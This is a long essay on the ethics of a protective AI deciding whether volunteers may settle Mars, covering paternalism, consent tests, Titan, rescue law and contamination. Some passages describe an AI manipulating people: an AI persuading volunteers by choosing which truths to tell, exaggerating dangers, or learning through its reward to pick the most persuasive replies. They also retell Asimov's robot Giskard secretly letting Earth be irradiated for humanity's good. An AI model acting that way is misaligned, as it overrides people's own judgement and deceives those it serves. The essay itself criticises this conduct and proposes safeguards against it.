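A sufficiently capable AI might do more than replace the hundred as builders. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody's effort serves any practical purpose, because machines do everything better. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that this goes further than losing one's job. Even self-improvement would no longer need any work, because tiny robots could exercise your body while you slept and an AI could edit a new skill directly into your brain. Robots on Mars are nowhere near this, but a protector that plans decades ahead should ask whether there would still be a case for going under those conditions.

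Bostrom is fairly optimistic that people could still have great pleasure and beauty, and an AI could set them absorbing tasks, which he calls "artificial purpose". They could also love and appreciate what is good without producing any of it. Hammerton accepts that this might make a life meaningful but objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh the pleasures against the meaning that people lose. The AI would face the same problem in deciding whether a rich, safe life on Earth makes up for not being allowed to go to Mars.

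Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* discusses a series of cases from Bostrom for people who find such a life too much like cheating. You could climb Everest on foot even though machines could carry you. If you want your effort to matter to somebody, another person could promise to be miserable unless you reach the top, though the reviewer finds this gimmicky. You could also take up religious rituals such as fasting, which a robot can't do for you.

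An AI can't live on Mars for someone, just as it can't fast for them. Volunteers who want to live there therefore lose nothing when AI improves, and they gain a safer trip. Building the base by hand is unnecessary but worth doing for its own sake, like climbing Everest on foot.

Volunteers who want to be needed are in a harder position. A settler who mends the air plant saves ninety-nine other people, which is more than most jobs on Earth offer. But those people need saving only because the settlers turned down the AI's help, and that comes close to the promise to be miserable. One difference is that nobody in the settlement has to pretend. The settlers' purpose is real, but only because people will suffocate if the plant stops, whatever their reason for coming.

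Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines are absent and a fall can kill. Astral Codex Ten likes the idea but raises the case of a climber lying in a crevasse who changes their mind and shouts for help. Rescue on request would save that climber, but everyone entering the zone would know that help was available, and some would feel that the danger had gone. I expect many climbers would accept this, since they already carry radios. On Mars, the AI could keep a reserve of air that settlers must ask for, and let those who object decide in advance how hard it should be to get. It should not hide the reserve, because the settlers would then be living in a mild version of Nozick's experience machine.

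People who stay at home might also benefit from having a frontier. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2015) discusses Francis Fukuyama's worry that a peaceful, united world would lose "the willingness to risk one's life for a purely abstract goal", along with its art and philosophy. Crawford thinks exploration could keep such a world lively, because people can't imagine truly new things and have to discover them. Robots can make many of these discoveries, but what Crawford, borrowing from Mill, calls different experiments in living need people who live differently. This is a good reason to want settlements eventually, but it applies equally to safe ones.

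Asimov built his novel *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) around the same choice. The people of the planet Aurora live for centuries and leave their work to robots. Stoskopf (2019), in *The Robots of Dawn and Robots and Empire*, summarises the plot, in which an Earth detective, Elijah Baley, tries to clear the roboticist Fastolfe of destroying a humanlike robot. The case affects a political dispute over who should settle new planets. Fastolfe's opponent Amadiro wants humanlike robots to prepare them, so that Aurorans can move in once the planets are comfortable. Fastolfe, the only person who knows how to make such robots, wants the short-lived people of Earth to do the settling themselves, because he thinks long, easy lives have made Aurorans too cautious. Baley succeeds, and Earth's people get the chance to settle new planets.

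Asimov decided how the settlers would fare, so their success proves nothing. But each politician has a point the other misses. Amadiro's people might wait forever for a comfortable enough planet, while Fastolfe's settlers will die of things robots could have prevented without spoiling anything. A protector could let robots make a place survivable and leave people to build the town. Some volunteers will want bare ground and others will want a finished flat, and the two groups needn't live in the same settlement.

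The culprit is Giskard, a telepathic robot who had been secretly judging whether to help Earth's people settle new worlds. In the sequel, *Robots and Empire* (1985), a plotter sets off a device that will slowly make Earth too radioactive to live on, and Giskard lets it happen because he believes humanity will be better off once it has to leave. However much volunteers gain by going, that can't justify driving out people who want to stay.

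### Objections to the value of going

Some of the hundred will mainly want to be famous. Howe quotes Messner admitting that he wanted to be the first person to climb Everest alone, and Loewenstein's climbers wanted to impress people too. But vanity doesn't make a climb less of an achievement, and many people have valued honour highly. Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, criticises Bostrom for saying so little about it. The main problem is that glory goes to whoever arrives first, which tempts volunteers to leave before robots have tested the landers. A protector with authority over every ship can fix this by requiring them all to pass the same tests, so that careful volunteers don't lose the race.

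The hundred's wish to go may also be an adaptive preference, one formed to fit a narrow set of options. People whose work has disappeared might talk themselves into wanting to live on Mars. If that is the cause, the humane response is to improve their lives on Earth and then ask again. Some will change their minds, but a preference that survives better alternatives deserves respect wherever it came from. The objection also applies to people who stay, since someone who grew up under a protector may prefer safety only because they were never offered anything else.

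A safer challenge might also satisfy the volunteers. The philosopher Kevin Krein, whose argument Ebert and Robertson discuss, points out that there are much easier ways to get exhilaration than climbing mountains. Ebert and Robertson answer that it isn't the same exhilaration. They cite Louis Lachenal, who could no longer climb seriously after frostbite on Annapurna and tried dangerous driving instead, without finding what he had lost. His story shows that substitutes can fail, but not that they always do, or that the difference is worth an 18 per cent risk of death. The AI could let the volunteers find out for themselves by spending a year running a sealed base in Antarctica. Any who come back satisfied need not go to Mars, and the rest will be able to answer Krein from experience.

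The value of going in person is harder to defend for volunteers who die early. Howe says death may be an authentic experience but is "an unproductive one". A volunteer who dies on landing never lives on Mars, builds nothing and learns very little. Defenders can reply that trying has value of its own. If achievements are good because they exercise will and reason, years of training do that too, so a brave failure isn't worthless. People still admire Scott's polar party, but those men had walked to the pole, and a passenger in an exploding ship has done much less.

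One-way settlers succeed only if they build a settlement that works, and to do that they must survive for years after they arrive. Anyone who values the venture as an achievement therefore has a reason to keep them alive, as the protective AI does.

In the earlier example, a 35-year-old who goes to Mars can expect about 26.5 more years of life, compared with 50 at home. If the value of a life is simply the sum of its years, each year after leaving must be worth nearly 1.9 times a year on Earth for going to be as good as staying. This measure is rough, and many people would reject it, since one finished piece of work can matter more than a decade of comfort. Volunteers can still use it to ask themselves whether they expect to live almost twice as well on Mars. If the AI could remove all the danger after the first year, the required ratio would fall from nearly 1.9 to about 1.2.

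## Testing whether the volunteers' consent is sound

Suppose the hundred volunteers have read the forecast, know that robots could do the work, and have decided that life on Mars is worth it even though it will probably shorten their lives by years. Their signatures alone don't show that their consent is sound, because people also agree to dangerous things when they are drunk, deceived, short of money or in love. So the AI needs checks that a volunteer can pass or fail, and it must be able to explain the result to anyone it turns away.

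### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's sliding standard

In *On Liberty*, Mill allowed a bystander to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. When the danger was not certain, Mill thought only the man himself could judge whether his reason for crossing was good enough. Other people should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

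In the basic forecast, 82 per cent of the hundred volunteers survive the first year, and the AI has months to warn them before a ship leaves. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* attributes to Mill a soft paternalism, under which an AI that refuses a volunteer for their own good has to name a defect in the volunteer's decision.

Almost every decision has some defect, so the AI also needs to know how serious the defects must be to make consent unsound. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg put voluntariness on a scale, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. A choice ranks lower if someone makes it under threat, on the basis of a factual mistake or bad reasoning, in the wrong emotional state, or without much thought. It need only be "voluntary enough", and that standard rises with the size of the possible harm and how hard it is to undo. A quick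 yes may be enough for a bungee jump, but an 18 per cent chance of death on a journey with no return needs a choice close to the top of the scale.

Some invented numbers show why the standard should rise. Suppose ten of the hundred volunteers don't really want to go. An ordinary interview catches eight of them and wrongly fails nine of the other ninety. A stricter one catches nine and wrongly fails 27, so it keeps one more reluctant person at home but also turns away 18 more people who were sure. If those 18 can try again at the next launch window, they lose a total of 39 years to waiting, but they spend those years alive and at home. The reluctant volunteer, at 35, would lose 23.5 years of life on average and spend the other 26.5 on a planet they never wanted to live on. The stricter interview looks worth it here, but it would be much harder to defend if the 18 were all 70 and unlikely to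 get another chance.

Feinberg's standard is also easy to abuse. An AI that disliked the venture could keep making its checks stricter until nobody passed, which would ban going to Mars in the name of soft paternalism. To guard against this, the AI should set its checks before it meets any volunteers and try them on people whose dangerous choices hardly anyone questions, such as bomb disposal officers. If most of them fail, the checks are too strict.

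Arneson thinks Feinberg was too quick to dismiss people whose settled character is to act on impulse. Such people could complain that a careful interview tests whether they choose the way other people do. That complaint might be fair against a rule for cliff diving, but Mars volunteers have to wait for a ship, and an impulsive person's wishes will change many times before it leaves.

### Four conditions

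In 2014 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine considered whether NASA could send astronauts on missions that would break its own health standards. The committee's chapter *Recommendations for Ethics Responsibilities and Decision Framework* lists three widely accepted conditions for valid consent: competence, freedom from undue pressure, and enough understanding of what one is agreeing to. For a one-way mission, the AI should add a fourth condition, that the volunteer's decision is stable over time, because a settler who has second thoughts can't return.

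| Condition | What the AI could look for | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A decision that depends on the risk | Giving the same answer whether 18 or all 100 are likely to die |
| Understanding | An account, in the volunteer's own words, of how the venture could kill them | Expecting a rescue that nobody could send |
| Freedom from pressure | A private chance to refuse at no cost | Having to go to save a deposit, a job or a marriage |
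| Stability | The same answer on several occasions, months apart | Answers that change with the volunteer's mood or company |

It makes more sense to test volunteers' competence by asking whether the danger affects their decision than by asking whether they love adventure. Lin and Abney, in *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*, ask whether Mars One was exploiting people with "an overdeveloped sense of adventure" when it recruited for a one-way trip. But if a love of adventure made people unfit to decide, no volunteer could pass, because wanting to go would be disqualifying. A volunteer who would go if the AI predicted 18 deaths, but not if it predicted 63, is weighing the risk. One who would board a ship that was certain to crash may want to die, and should see a doctor before anyone asks for consent.

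### What astronauts can and cannot teach the AI

The committee used the phrase "informed decision making" for astronauts instead of "informed consent". Informed consent comes from medicine, where a doctor usually knows far more than the patient. Astronauts are closer to experts. NASA gives them detailed risk data throughout their training and involves them in analysing it, so they can think about the dangers fairly calmly, long before anyone offers them a place on a mission. The committee compared them to sophisticated investors, whom American courts protect less than ordinary ones. But it quoted a ruling that even these investors, "like all others, are entitled to the truth". It also saw astronauts as partly co-venturers, who share a risk in pursuit of their own goals as well as NASA's.

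Even so, the committee did not think an astronaut's agreement settled every question about risk. Astronauts' work, psychology and culture incline them to accept the dangers of spaceflight, so their willingness to fly is weak evidence that a flight is reasonable. NASA already requires the responsible managers, as well as the astronauts, to formally accept the remaining risk. The same caution applies to the hundred volunteers, because they selected themselves from the planet's whole population by being willing to leave.

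Astronauts are also under pressure because flights are rare. After years of training, they may feel unable to turn down a mission, or an experiment on it, when they might never get another flight. According to the committee, under NASA's rules an astronaut who declined to take part in research during a flight could lose their place on it. Refusing was not supposed to affect an astronaut's career, but NASA could consider it when choosing crews for similar research.

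A Mars volunteer would feel this even more strongly, with one launch window every 26 months and one protector deciding who goes. Many would already have sold their homes and said goodbye. The AI could make it easier to withdraw by holding a place on a later ship for anyone who does, returning their money, and never telling the others why they aren't coming. It should interview couples and relatives separately.

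The AI should also train at least two people for every essential job. Otherwise the group's only doctor might go for the sake of the ninety-nine others, because dropping out might cancel their trip. If the group lost its only doctor, the AI would have to ask everyone else for consent again, because they had agreed to live in a settlement with a doctor.

### Consent that nobody can take back

A settler who changes their mind three weeks after launching for Mars cannot turn back, whereas a participant in a medical trial can normally leave at any time. Some people would conclude that nobody can validly consent to a one-way mission.

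That seems too strong. A living kidney donor can't get the kidney back, but we accept their consent because they could refuse right up to the anaesthetic. Feinberg, too, gives people authority over their own futures. Arneson illustrates this with young adults who take up smoking for style, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, their later regret gives nobody the right to stop them now. So the AI has no right to refuse a volunteer merely because it predicts that they will regret going. But if it expects twenty of the survivors to wish within five years that they had stayed at home, it should tell the volunteers, because that regret is one of the risks of going.

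Mill would not enforce a contract by which someone sold themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all of it. Settling on Mars is only partly comparable, because distance keeps settlers there and they need not have a master. But whoever controls the air supply has great power over people who can't leave. The AI should keep every other choice open to settlers, including the right to refuse an experiment, a medical treatment or a dangerous drive, because volunteers who agree to live on Mars have not agreed in advance to everything that anyone might ask of them there.

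Volunteers can't withdraw after launch, so the AI has to do all its checking beforehand, and one of its best checks is to wait and ask again. Suppose a volunteer with a passing enthusiasm has an even chance of saying yes on any given day. The chance of that volunteer saying yes in all four of four interviews held on different days is only 1 in 16. A committed volunteer might have a 2 per cent chance of saying no in any one interview because of a bad day, which gives about an 8 per cent chance of at least one no in four interviews. One refusal should therefore lead to another conversation rather than permanent exclusion.

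This arithmetic is too generous because it treats each interview as independent. People like to be consistent, so a volunteer who has already agreed three times and attended their own farewell party will find it easy to agree again. The AI should vary the circumstances of the interviews as well as the dates. It could ask once after a few months in a sealed habitat, once after a long stay at home with family, and once after a serious accident on another mission. Launch windows are 26 months apart, so the AI can do all of this without delaying anyone who applies early.

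The committee recommended reviewing a mission repeatedly between its provisional approval and its launch, because people often stick to an earlier decision and ignore what they have learned since. The recommendation was about the ethical review of whole missions, but volunteers can make the same mistake. The AI should therefore ask each volunteer whether they still consent whenever the forecast gets noticeably worse, and again just before they board.

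Once someone has passed every check, making them wait longer for their own good is hard paternalism. Arneson would sometimes allow it, arguing that no right is absolute and that refusing ever to interfere is "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the person stands to lose an enormous amount. This could justify making a determined volunteer wait another week within the same launch window. It's a much weaker argument for making them miss the window, which would take more than two years from the life they have chosen.

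### Understanding a risk that has no number

The committee accepted that many dangers of long spaceflights cannot be quantified precisely and that others are unforeseen. It thought people could still make an informed decision, as long as NASA explained the uncertainty to them as well as the risks it could measure.

How the AI explains the risk could change whether a volunteer consents. Suppose it has three estimates of early deaths among the hundred. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that 18 is about right, a 30 per cent chance for 45 and a 20 per cent chance for 63. The weighted average is 35 deaths. A volunteer who would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent would say yes if told only "18" and no if told only "35". The AI should therefore give volunteers all three estimates and say how likely it thinks each one is.

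Even a rough range for the effects of decades in low gravity would be guesswork. But volunteers can understand that their heart or bones might fail, that no hospital on Mars could help, and that they would be among the first people to find out. The AI could ask them which parts of the forecast come from measurements and which are guesses, and what they would do if the worst guess proved right. Someone who answers that doctors will surely have solved the problem by then has not understood the risk.

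A blanket warning about "unknown risks" does much less. It can also hide risks that the organiser knows about, or could easily discover.

### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic* and killed all five people aboard. Three had paid to be there. The pilot, Stockton Rush, was chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that built the craft.

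OceanGate warned its passengers thoroughly in writing. OceanGate Expeditions' *Waiver and Release of Liability Agreement* (2023) described Titan as an "experimental" vessel that no regulator had approved, made of materials not widely used in crewed submersibles. Passengers acknowledged that a failure could kill them and that as few as 13 dives had reached the depth of the *Titanic*. They could decline any dive. They accepted all risks, "both known and unknown", and gave up their right to sue even if OceanGate was negligent.

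Mike Reiss, a television writer who had travelled on Titan the year before, thought this was enough. Business Insider quotes him as saying that nobody was "caught off-guard", because the waiver mentioned death so often. Passengers did know they could die. A careful reader could also have worked out from the number of dives that OceanGate's record proved very little. By the method used earlier for test landings, 13 successes put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 21 per cent on the chance of failure per dive.

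But the company also gave passengers reasons to feel safe. Passengers affirmed in OceanGate Expeditions' *2023 Titanic MS Crew Agreement* (2022) that Titan had been "extensively tested". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that Rush had falsely claimed large safety margins, misled passengers about testing, and exaggerated the number of test dives on the final hull. When OceanGate cancelled its 2019 season, its letter to customers blamed the loss of a support ship and did not mention that its staff had found a large crack in Titan's first hull.

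Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that a loud bang rang out as Titan surfaced from a dive in 2022, and that its replacement hull responded differently to strain on later dives. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, OceanGate had the data to see this change but never analysed it properly. Deliso also reports that Titan had 118 equipment problems in two seasons. The waiver mentioned neither the bang nor the equipment problems, so the passengers who signed it accepted "unknown" risks that were partly recorded in OceanGate's own files.

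OceanGate did not know the true odds, so it could not have told its passengers what they were. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that the company did not know how many dives to that depth the hull would survive. The company relied on an acoustic alarm to give the crew time to surface, but had not shown that the alarm would sound early enough. Without citing any probabilities, OceanGate could still have told its passengers, in terms anyone could understand, that the hull might be wearing out, that its readings had changed after a bang, and that nobody knew how many dives it had left.

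The passengers were also less free to refuse than they seemed. OceanGate typically emailed them a draft of the waiver to read in advance, but left the detailed discussion and the signing until they had paid and travelled to the port. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate chose this timing to pressure passengers, and that it did the same before the last dive. The company spent their fees on running costs and did not guarantee refunds. A passenger with doubts could stay on the ship, but might lose a great deal of money.

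A protective AI could avoid most of this by discussing the dangers before it took any money or allowed anyone to sell a house. It should also introduce volunteers to people who think the venture is a mistake. At OceanGate, a director of engineering refused to approve the 2019 expedition, and the company fired him soon afterwards. In 2018, outside specialists had drafted a letter warning of a possible catastrophe. A passenger would probably have learned more from an hour alone with any of these people than from the waiver, and some passengers might have stayed ashore.

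### When the adviser can change people's minds

A protective AI could have too much influence over volunteers' choices even if it never misled anyone as Rush did. The committee could treat astronauts as sophisticated because they knew nearly as much about the risks as NASA did. Compared with the AI, even an astronaut would be more like a patient facing a doctor. The AI would know the odds better than the volunteers and could probably talk many of them into or out of going.

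*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the best large test of how well AI can persuade people. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model. For most participants, the model was instructed to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average.

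In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive methods would raise this to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations with two of the models moved people 41 and 52 per cent more than 200-word messages by the same models. A month after people talked to one of them, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

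The models needed little information about a person to persuade them. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to persuasiveness on average, while telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added more than two. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. So the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, and an AI that told only the truth might persuade people just as well.

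People may hold much more firmly to a decision about leaving Earth for good than to an answer they give by moving a slider on a political question, which has no consequences for them. But the newest models in the experiments date from the first half of 2025, and a protector would have two years with each volunteer instead of nine minutes, so it would be rash to assume that its influence was small.

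A ban on lying would therefore not be enough, because the AI could steer people by choosing which true things to tell them and how many. It should write one briefing for everyone before it knows who has applied, and let both supporters and opponents of the venture correct the text. The committee wanted NASA to take independent advice from people with differing but credible views, and the same kind of panel could review the briefing. Volunteers should read the briefing before they discuss it with the AI, because the AI influences people most in conversation. When they do talk, the AI should answer what they ask, add anything they need to correct a mistake, and keep a record that outsiders can check.

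The experiments also suggest that nobody should train or reward a protector according to how many volunteers go or stay. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picking the one that a second model predicted would change the person's mind most. A protector rewarded for volunteers' decisions could learn to choose its replies in a similar way without anyone intending it.

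The AI can check its briefing for bias by giving two accurate versions to separate groups and comparing their answers. A hundred volunteers are too few. With fifty in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten percentage points. Detecting a real difference between 50 and 60 per cent willingness would take about 400 people in each group, so the AI should run the test on members of the public who aren't about to leave. If the wording changes many people's answers, the AI should rewrite the briefing before any volunteer sees it.

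Volunteers should also have at least a month without advice from the AI before each confirmation. In the experiments, more than half of the effect had faded after a month, but a good part remained, so a pause can't replace the other limits.

A protective AI would have more reason to talk people out of going than into it, since its job is to keep them alive. Arneson describes someone who exaggerates the dangers of smoking to a friend, Sally, so that she won't start. The lie is well meant, but it replaces her judgement of what matters in her life with the liar's. If the AI exaggerated the danger of a Mars landing, it would impose hard paternalism on volunteers who thought they had made up their own minds.

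Some volunteers will ask the AI what it would do in their place. Refusing to answer would be odd and a little insulting. But the AI also decides whether they can go, so they may take its opinion as an instruction. It should wait until they have recorded their own decision, then give its view once, with reasons, and make clear that disagreeing won't disqualify them.

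## Counting the risks to people who did not volunteer

Volunteers who pass every test of consent can still accept the risk only for themselves. Mill thought society should let people ruin their own lives, but could step in when they harmed others. If a man drank until he couldn't support his children, Mill thought society could punish him for failing the children, though not for the drinking. A protective AI can reason the same way. It has to find out who else the venture would hurt, and whether those people's agreement, a payment, insurance or a better design could deal with the harm.

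| Who bears the cost | What could remove most of it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Children and other dependants | Money set aside, or a later departure | The loss of a parent's company |
| Crewmates | Consent, and a base divided into sections | Mistakes that still kill neighbours |
| Rescuers | Robots and spare equipment on Mars | Emergencies that robots can't handle |
| Taxpayers | Private money and a rescue deposit | Little, if the volunteers pay in full |
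| Scientists looking for life | Searching first and sealing waste | Contamination that nobody can undo |

### Families left behind

A one-way settler who leaves a child behind will never live with that child again, whereas a soldier may come home. Life insurance is a poor remedy because it pays only if the parent dies, and a living settler on Mars may have no way to send money home. The volunteer should therefore set aside money for the child before leaving. When Scott was dying in the Antarctic in 1912, with a two-year-old son at home, he could only write a message asking his country to provide for the families. The public gave generously, but the families of less famous explorers couldn't have counted on that.

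Money doesn't replace a parent, and a five-year-old can't agree to the loss, so waiting helps more than compensation. In the earlier example, the risk of the journey starts at 20 per cent and halves at every launch window. A 35-year-old who waits six windows, until the child is 18, can expect 36.9 years on Mars, compared with 40 for leaving at once. Three years seems little to give up so that the child can grow up with the parent. If the risk didn't fall at all, though, the parent would lose more than ten expected years by waiting and would have a stronger complaint.

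Partners and adult children may grieve and may have a claim to money or care, but adults can already leave a marriage or emigrate without their family's permission. Children born in a settlement would not have consented to its risks, and human reproduction in low gravity is so untested that the National Academies still list how low gravity affects reproduction in even one plant and one animal species as a question for future Mars missions.

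### Crewmates who can kill each other by accident

The hundred volunteers agree to depend on one another, so consent covers much of this risk, but the size of the risk depends on the design of the base. Suppose each settler has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making a mistake that destroys the only air supply. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent, nearly five times the total yearly hazard assumed earlier. If they live in ten sealed sections, each with its own air plant and ten people, a mistake kills at most ten people, and each settler's yearly risk from this cause falls to about 1 per cent.

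Emergencies can also change what crewmates owe each other. In September 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule left the International Space Station without its two astronauts because NASA doubted it was safe. The Space Review's *Planning for space rescue* describes how the station's crew made temporary places for them in a SpaceX capsule whose four seats were already assigned to others. Settlers should discuss such cases before they leave, including how much danger they will face to save one another and what they will do with a colleague who becomes careless, since they can take that person off air plant duty but can't send anyone home.

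### Rescue when nobody can come

Treaties oblige states to help astronauts in distress, but nobody can currently reach a crew stranded on the Moon. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* reported in March 2026 that NASA can't rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface. If the lander breaks down on the Moon or can't dock with the ship in lunar orbit, "the crew will be lost", according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Musk and Bezos Moon Landers Could Leave Artemis Astronauts Stranded*.

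Daleo reports in *Watchdog* that NASA "ruled out" rescue for the early landings. New Space Economy summarises the officials' reasons: a stranded crew would need extra supplies and a safe place to wait, someone would have to assemble and launch the rescue craft quickly, and spare ships are expensive. In July 2026, Lausson reported in *En cas de grave accident sur la Lune* that NASA still had no rescue plan for a lander that tips over or breaks down.

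Apollo crews had no rescuers either, as Spaceflight Now notes, but they landed in shorter craft on gentler ground. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires landers to tolerate only 8. Starship's elevator is also the crew's only way back inside. NASA's studies of crew survival cover only the immediate catastrophe, not the days that people might spend alive in a crippled lander. The agency has agreed to update the studies.

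Mars is much worse. If the air plant failed just after a launch window closed, a ship from Earth could not leave for nearly 26 months and would take another six to arrive. The space systems architect Brand Griffin told Aerospace America that launching rescuers from the ground was "not a credible solution" for either the Moon or Mars. Anything that could save the settlers, such as a second habitat, stored oxygen or repair robots, would have to be there already.

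The UN General Assembly's *Agreement on the Rescue of Astronauts* (1967) commits states to help a spacecraft's personnel who have "alighted" anywhere outside national territory, which would include Mars. But the duty binds only states "in a position to do so", so it never applies to a state that never builds a rescue ship. Grant Cates of the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, complained to The Space Review that nothing explicitly requires states to prepare.

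The wording leaves other gaps. According to Wood (2013), in *Applicability of Rescue and Return Provisions under the Outer Space Treaty*, scholars agree that "alighted" means the craft must have landed, but may disagree about whether an older treaty covers a crew adrift in space. The hundred might therefore have a right to help only after landing. Ling (2011), in *Does the Rescue Agreement Apply to Space Tourists*, notes that the drafters did not address private travellers. Sundahl, in *Rescuing Space Tourists*, wants states to read the treaties generously, but advises companies to arrange their own rescues rather than rely on them.

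The agreement also requires states to return astronauts "safely and promptly", with no exception for people who have emigrated and don't want to go home. The launching state must pay to recover stray equipment, such as a fuel tank, but the agreement doesn't specify who pays to recover a person.

The hundred can sign a waiver that limits how much others must risk to rescue them, but it shouldn't forbid anyone to help. The waiver can release other people from a duty to die for the settlers, which lets the AI promise potential rescuers that they need not go. But a private waiver can't cancel an obligation between states or bind a crewmate who wants help. Nor does it justify withholding a safe rescue. If a robot is standing outside with a spare pump, a form signed three years earlier is no excuse for withholding the pump, especially if the settler is now begging for it.

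People may also attempt a rescue despite the waiver. Ships and aircraft searched for *Titan* for four days, although its passengers had accepted the risk of death in writing. Suppose four rescuers have an even chance of saving ten settlers, but each rescuer faces a 10 per cent risk of dying. On average, the attempt would kill 0.4 rescuers and save five settlers, so an AI that tries to minimize deaths would send them. Rescuers can consent too, as mountain rescue teams do, and an employer can pay and insure them, but it is hard to refuse freely while ten people are suffocating.

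Robot rescuers remove that pressure, and with it the strongest objection on behalf of third parties, that strangers will die fetching people who chose to be in danger. They also free up seats, since a four-seat ship can bring back four people if it launches empty but only two if it carries two rescuers. China did something like this in November 2025, after a capsule docked at its Tiangong space station was damaged. It brought that capsule's crew home in the next crew's capsule, then launched an empty one for the people still aboard. But that was in Earth orbit, with a spare rocket nearly ready. binarybreakaway, in *Reliable Space Rescue is a Prerequisite for Continued Economic Opportunity in Space*, still judges reliable rescue on demand to be "years, possibly decades away".

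Robots won't be able to handle every emergency. The AI would have to decide in advance whether it would ever ask people to attempt a rescue after robots had failed, and tell the settlers before they left. If it rules this out, no human rescuers will be in danger, but some settlers will die whom a person could have saved.

### Taxpayers

Someone has to pay for robots and spare habitats. NASA's Office of Inspector General reports that the agency has committed nearly $7 billion to its Moon landers since 2019 and expects to spend over $18 billion by 2030. American taxpayers fund this whether or not they agree with it, though they can vote on who spends the money.

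The hundred volunteers could avoid most of this objection by paying for the venture themselves, including any rescue. For a 10 per cent chance of needing a 5 billion dollar rescue, a fair insurance premium would be 500 million dollars, or 5 million each. Few could afford that. They could instead accept a cheaper, more limited rescue, or ask the public for a subsidy and accept a refusal.

The AI's effort also has other uses. If the engineering that goes into a Mars ship could save a thousand hospital patients, those patients have a serious claim on it. But the same is true of the effort that goes into opera houses and sports stadiums, so this is a reason to limit the venture's budget, not to single the venture out because it is dangerous.

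### Scientists and the search for life

The search for life comes first among the National Academies' eleven aims for human missions to Mars, and settlers could spoil it by bringing microbes from Earth. In *Moon-to-Mars*, Benardini, Lalime and colleagues (2026) estimate that two people staying for 30 days would introduce about 2 × 10^15 organisms, 99 per cent of them in faeces. On the same assumptions, a hundred settlers would produce more than that every day.

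COSPAR (2024), the international committee that sets guidelines on contamination, limits an ordinary robotic lander to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Spores are a hardy, dormant form of bacteria, so this limit isn't directly comparable to a total count of bacteria. Even so, a habitat full of people could not be as clean as a robotic lander.

Better design can contain most of the microbes. Benardini and colleagues list proposals to keep waste in containers designed to last at least 50 years, but a town could last much longer. They also warn that crewed equipment leaks even when it works properly. COSPAR asks crews to let robots examine an unfamiliar site first, and to avoid contaminating "Special Regions", where Earth life might be able to grow. The National Academies' *Planetary Protection and Human Missions to Mars* (2021) discusses buffer zones around places that matter to the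 search for life. But COSPAR's policy is voluntary, and its guidelines for crews are not yet detailed enough for engineers to design to.

Tavares, Buckner and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices*, doubt that distance would help, citing preliminary models in which wind spreads even slight contamination over all of Mars. Ultraviolet light and extreme dryness kill many microbes there, but dead cells leave chemical traces that could still interfere with instruments looking for life.

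Other scientists worry that the rules are too strict. *Human Exploration of Mars Gets a Science Strategy* (2025) reports that the National Academies' first recommendation was an "evolution" of the guidelines, because the current ones limit astronauts' search for life. That is a fair argument for sending a few geologists with drills, but a weaker one for sending a hundred people to live on Mars.

Payment and insurance cannot undo the contamination of a planet, so the best remedy is to have robots search the most promising sites and seal up samples before anyone lands. Since no search can prove that Mars is lifeless, scientists could always ask for one more site, so the AI should agree on a list with them beforehand. Any life at unchecked sites would remain at risk. Tavares and colleagues think Martian microbes would deserve moral consideration for their own sake, in which case the loss would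 be to the microbes as well as to science. People who think only beings with feelings can be wronged will disagree.

### Responsibility for deaths the volunteers accepted

A protective AI might also object to its own role. Supplying the ship is more than not interfering. If 15 of the hundred die in a ship that the AI built, it will have helped cause their deaths, and it might not want to do that.

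Complicity usually means helping someone to do wrong. A getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery because the robbers wrong their victims. The hundred don't wrong anyone by risking their own lives, so once the AI has dealt with the harm to others, it is hard to see what wrong it would share in. Duels are a possible counterexample, since most people today would blame a man who lent the pistols for a fatal duel, even though both duellists had agreed to the risk. But duellists were trying to shoot each other, while everyone on the Mars ship is trying to stay alive. A mountain guide is a closer comparison. If an avalanche kills a client who understood the danger, few people blame the guide for agreeing to the climb, though they do blame a guide who ignored the forecast.

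The volunteers' consent covers only the dangers they knew about. If ten die in the kind of landing failure the AI described to them, and five more die because the AI missed a cracked valve it should have found, the AI is responsible for the five deaths from the valve. It also shares responsibility for harm to anyone who never agreed, such as a child left without support.

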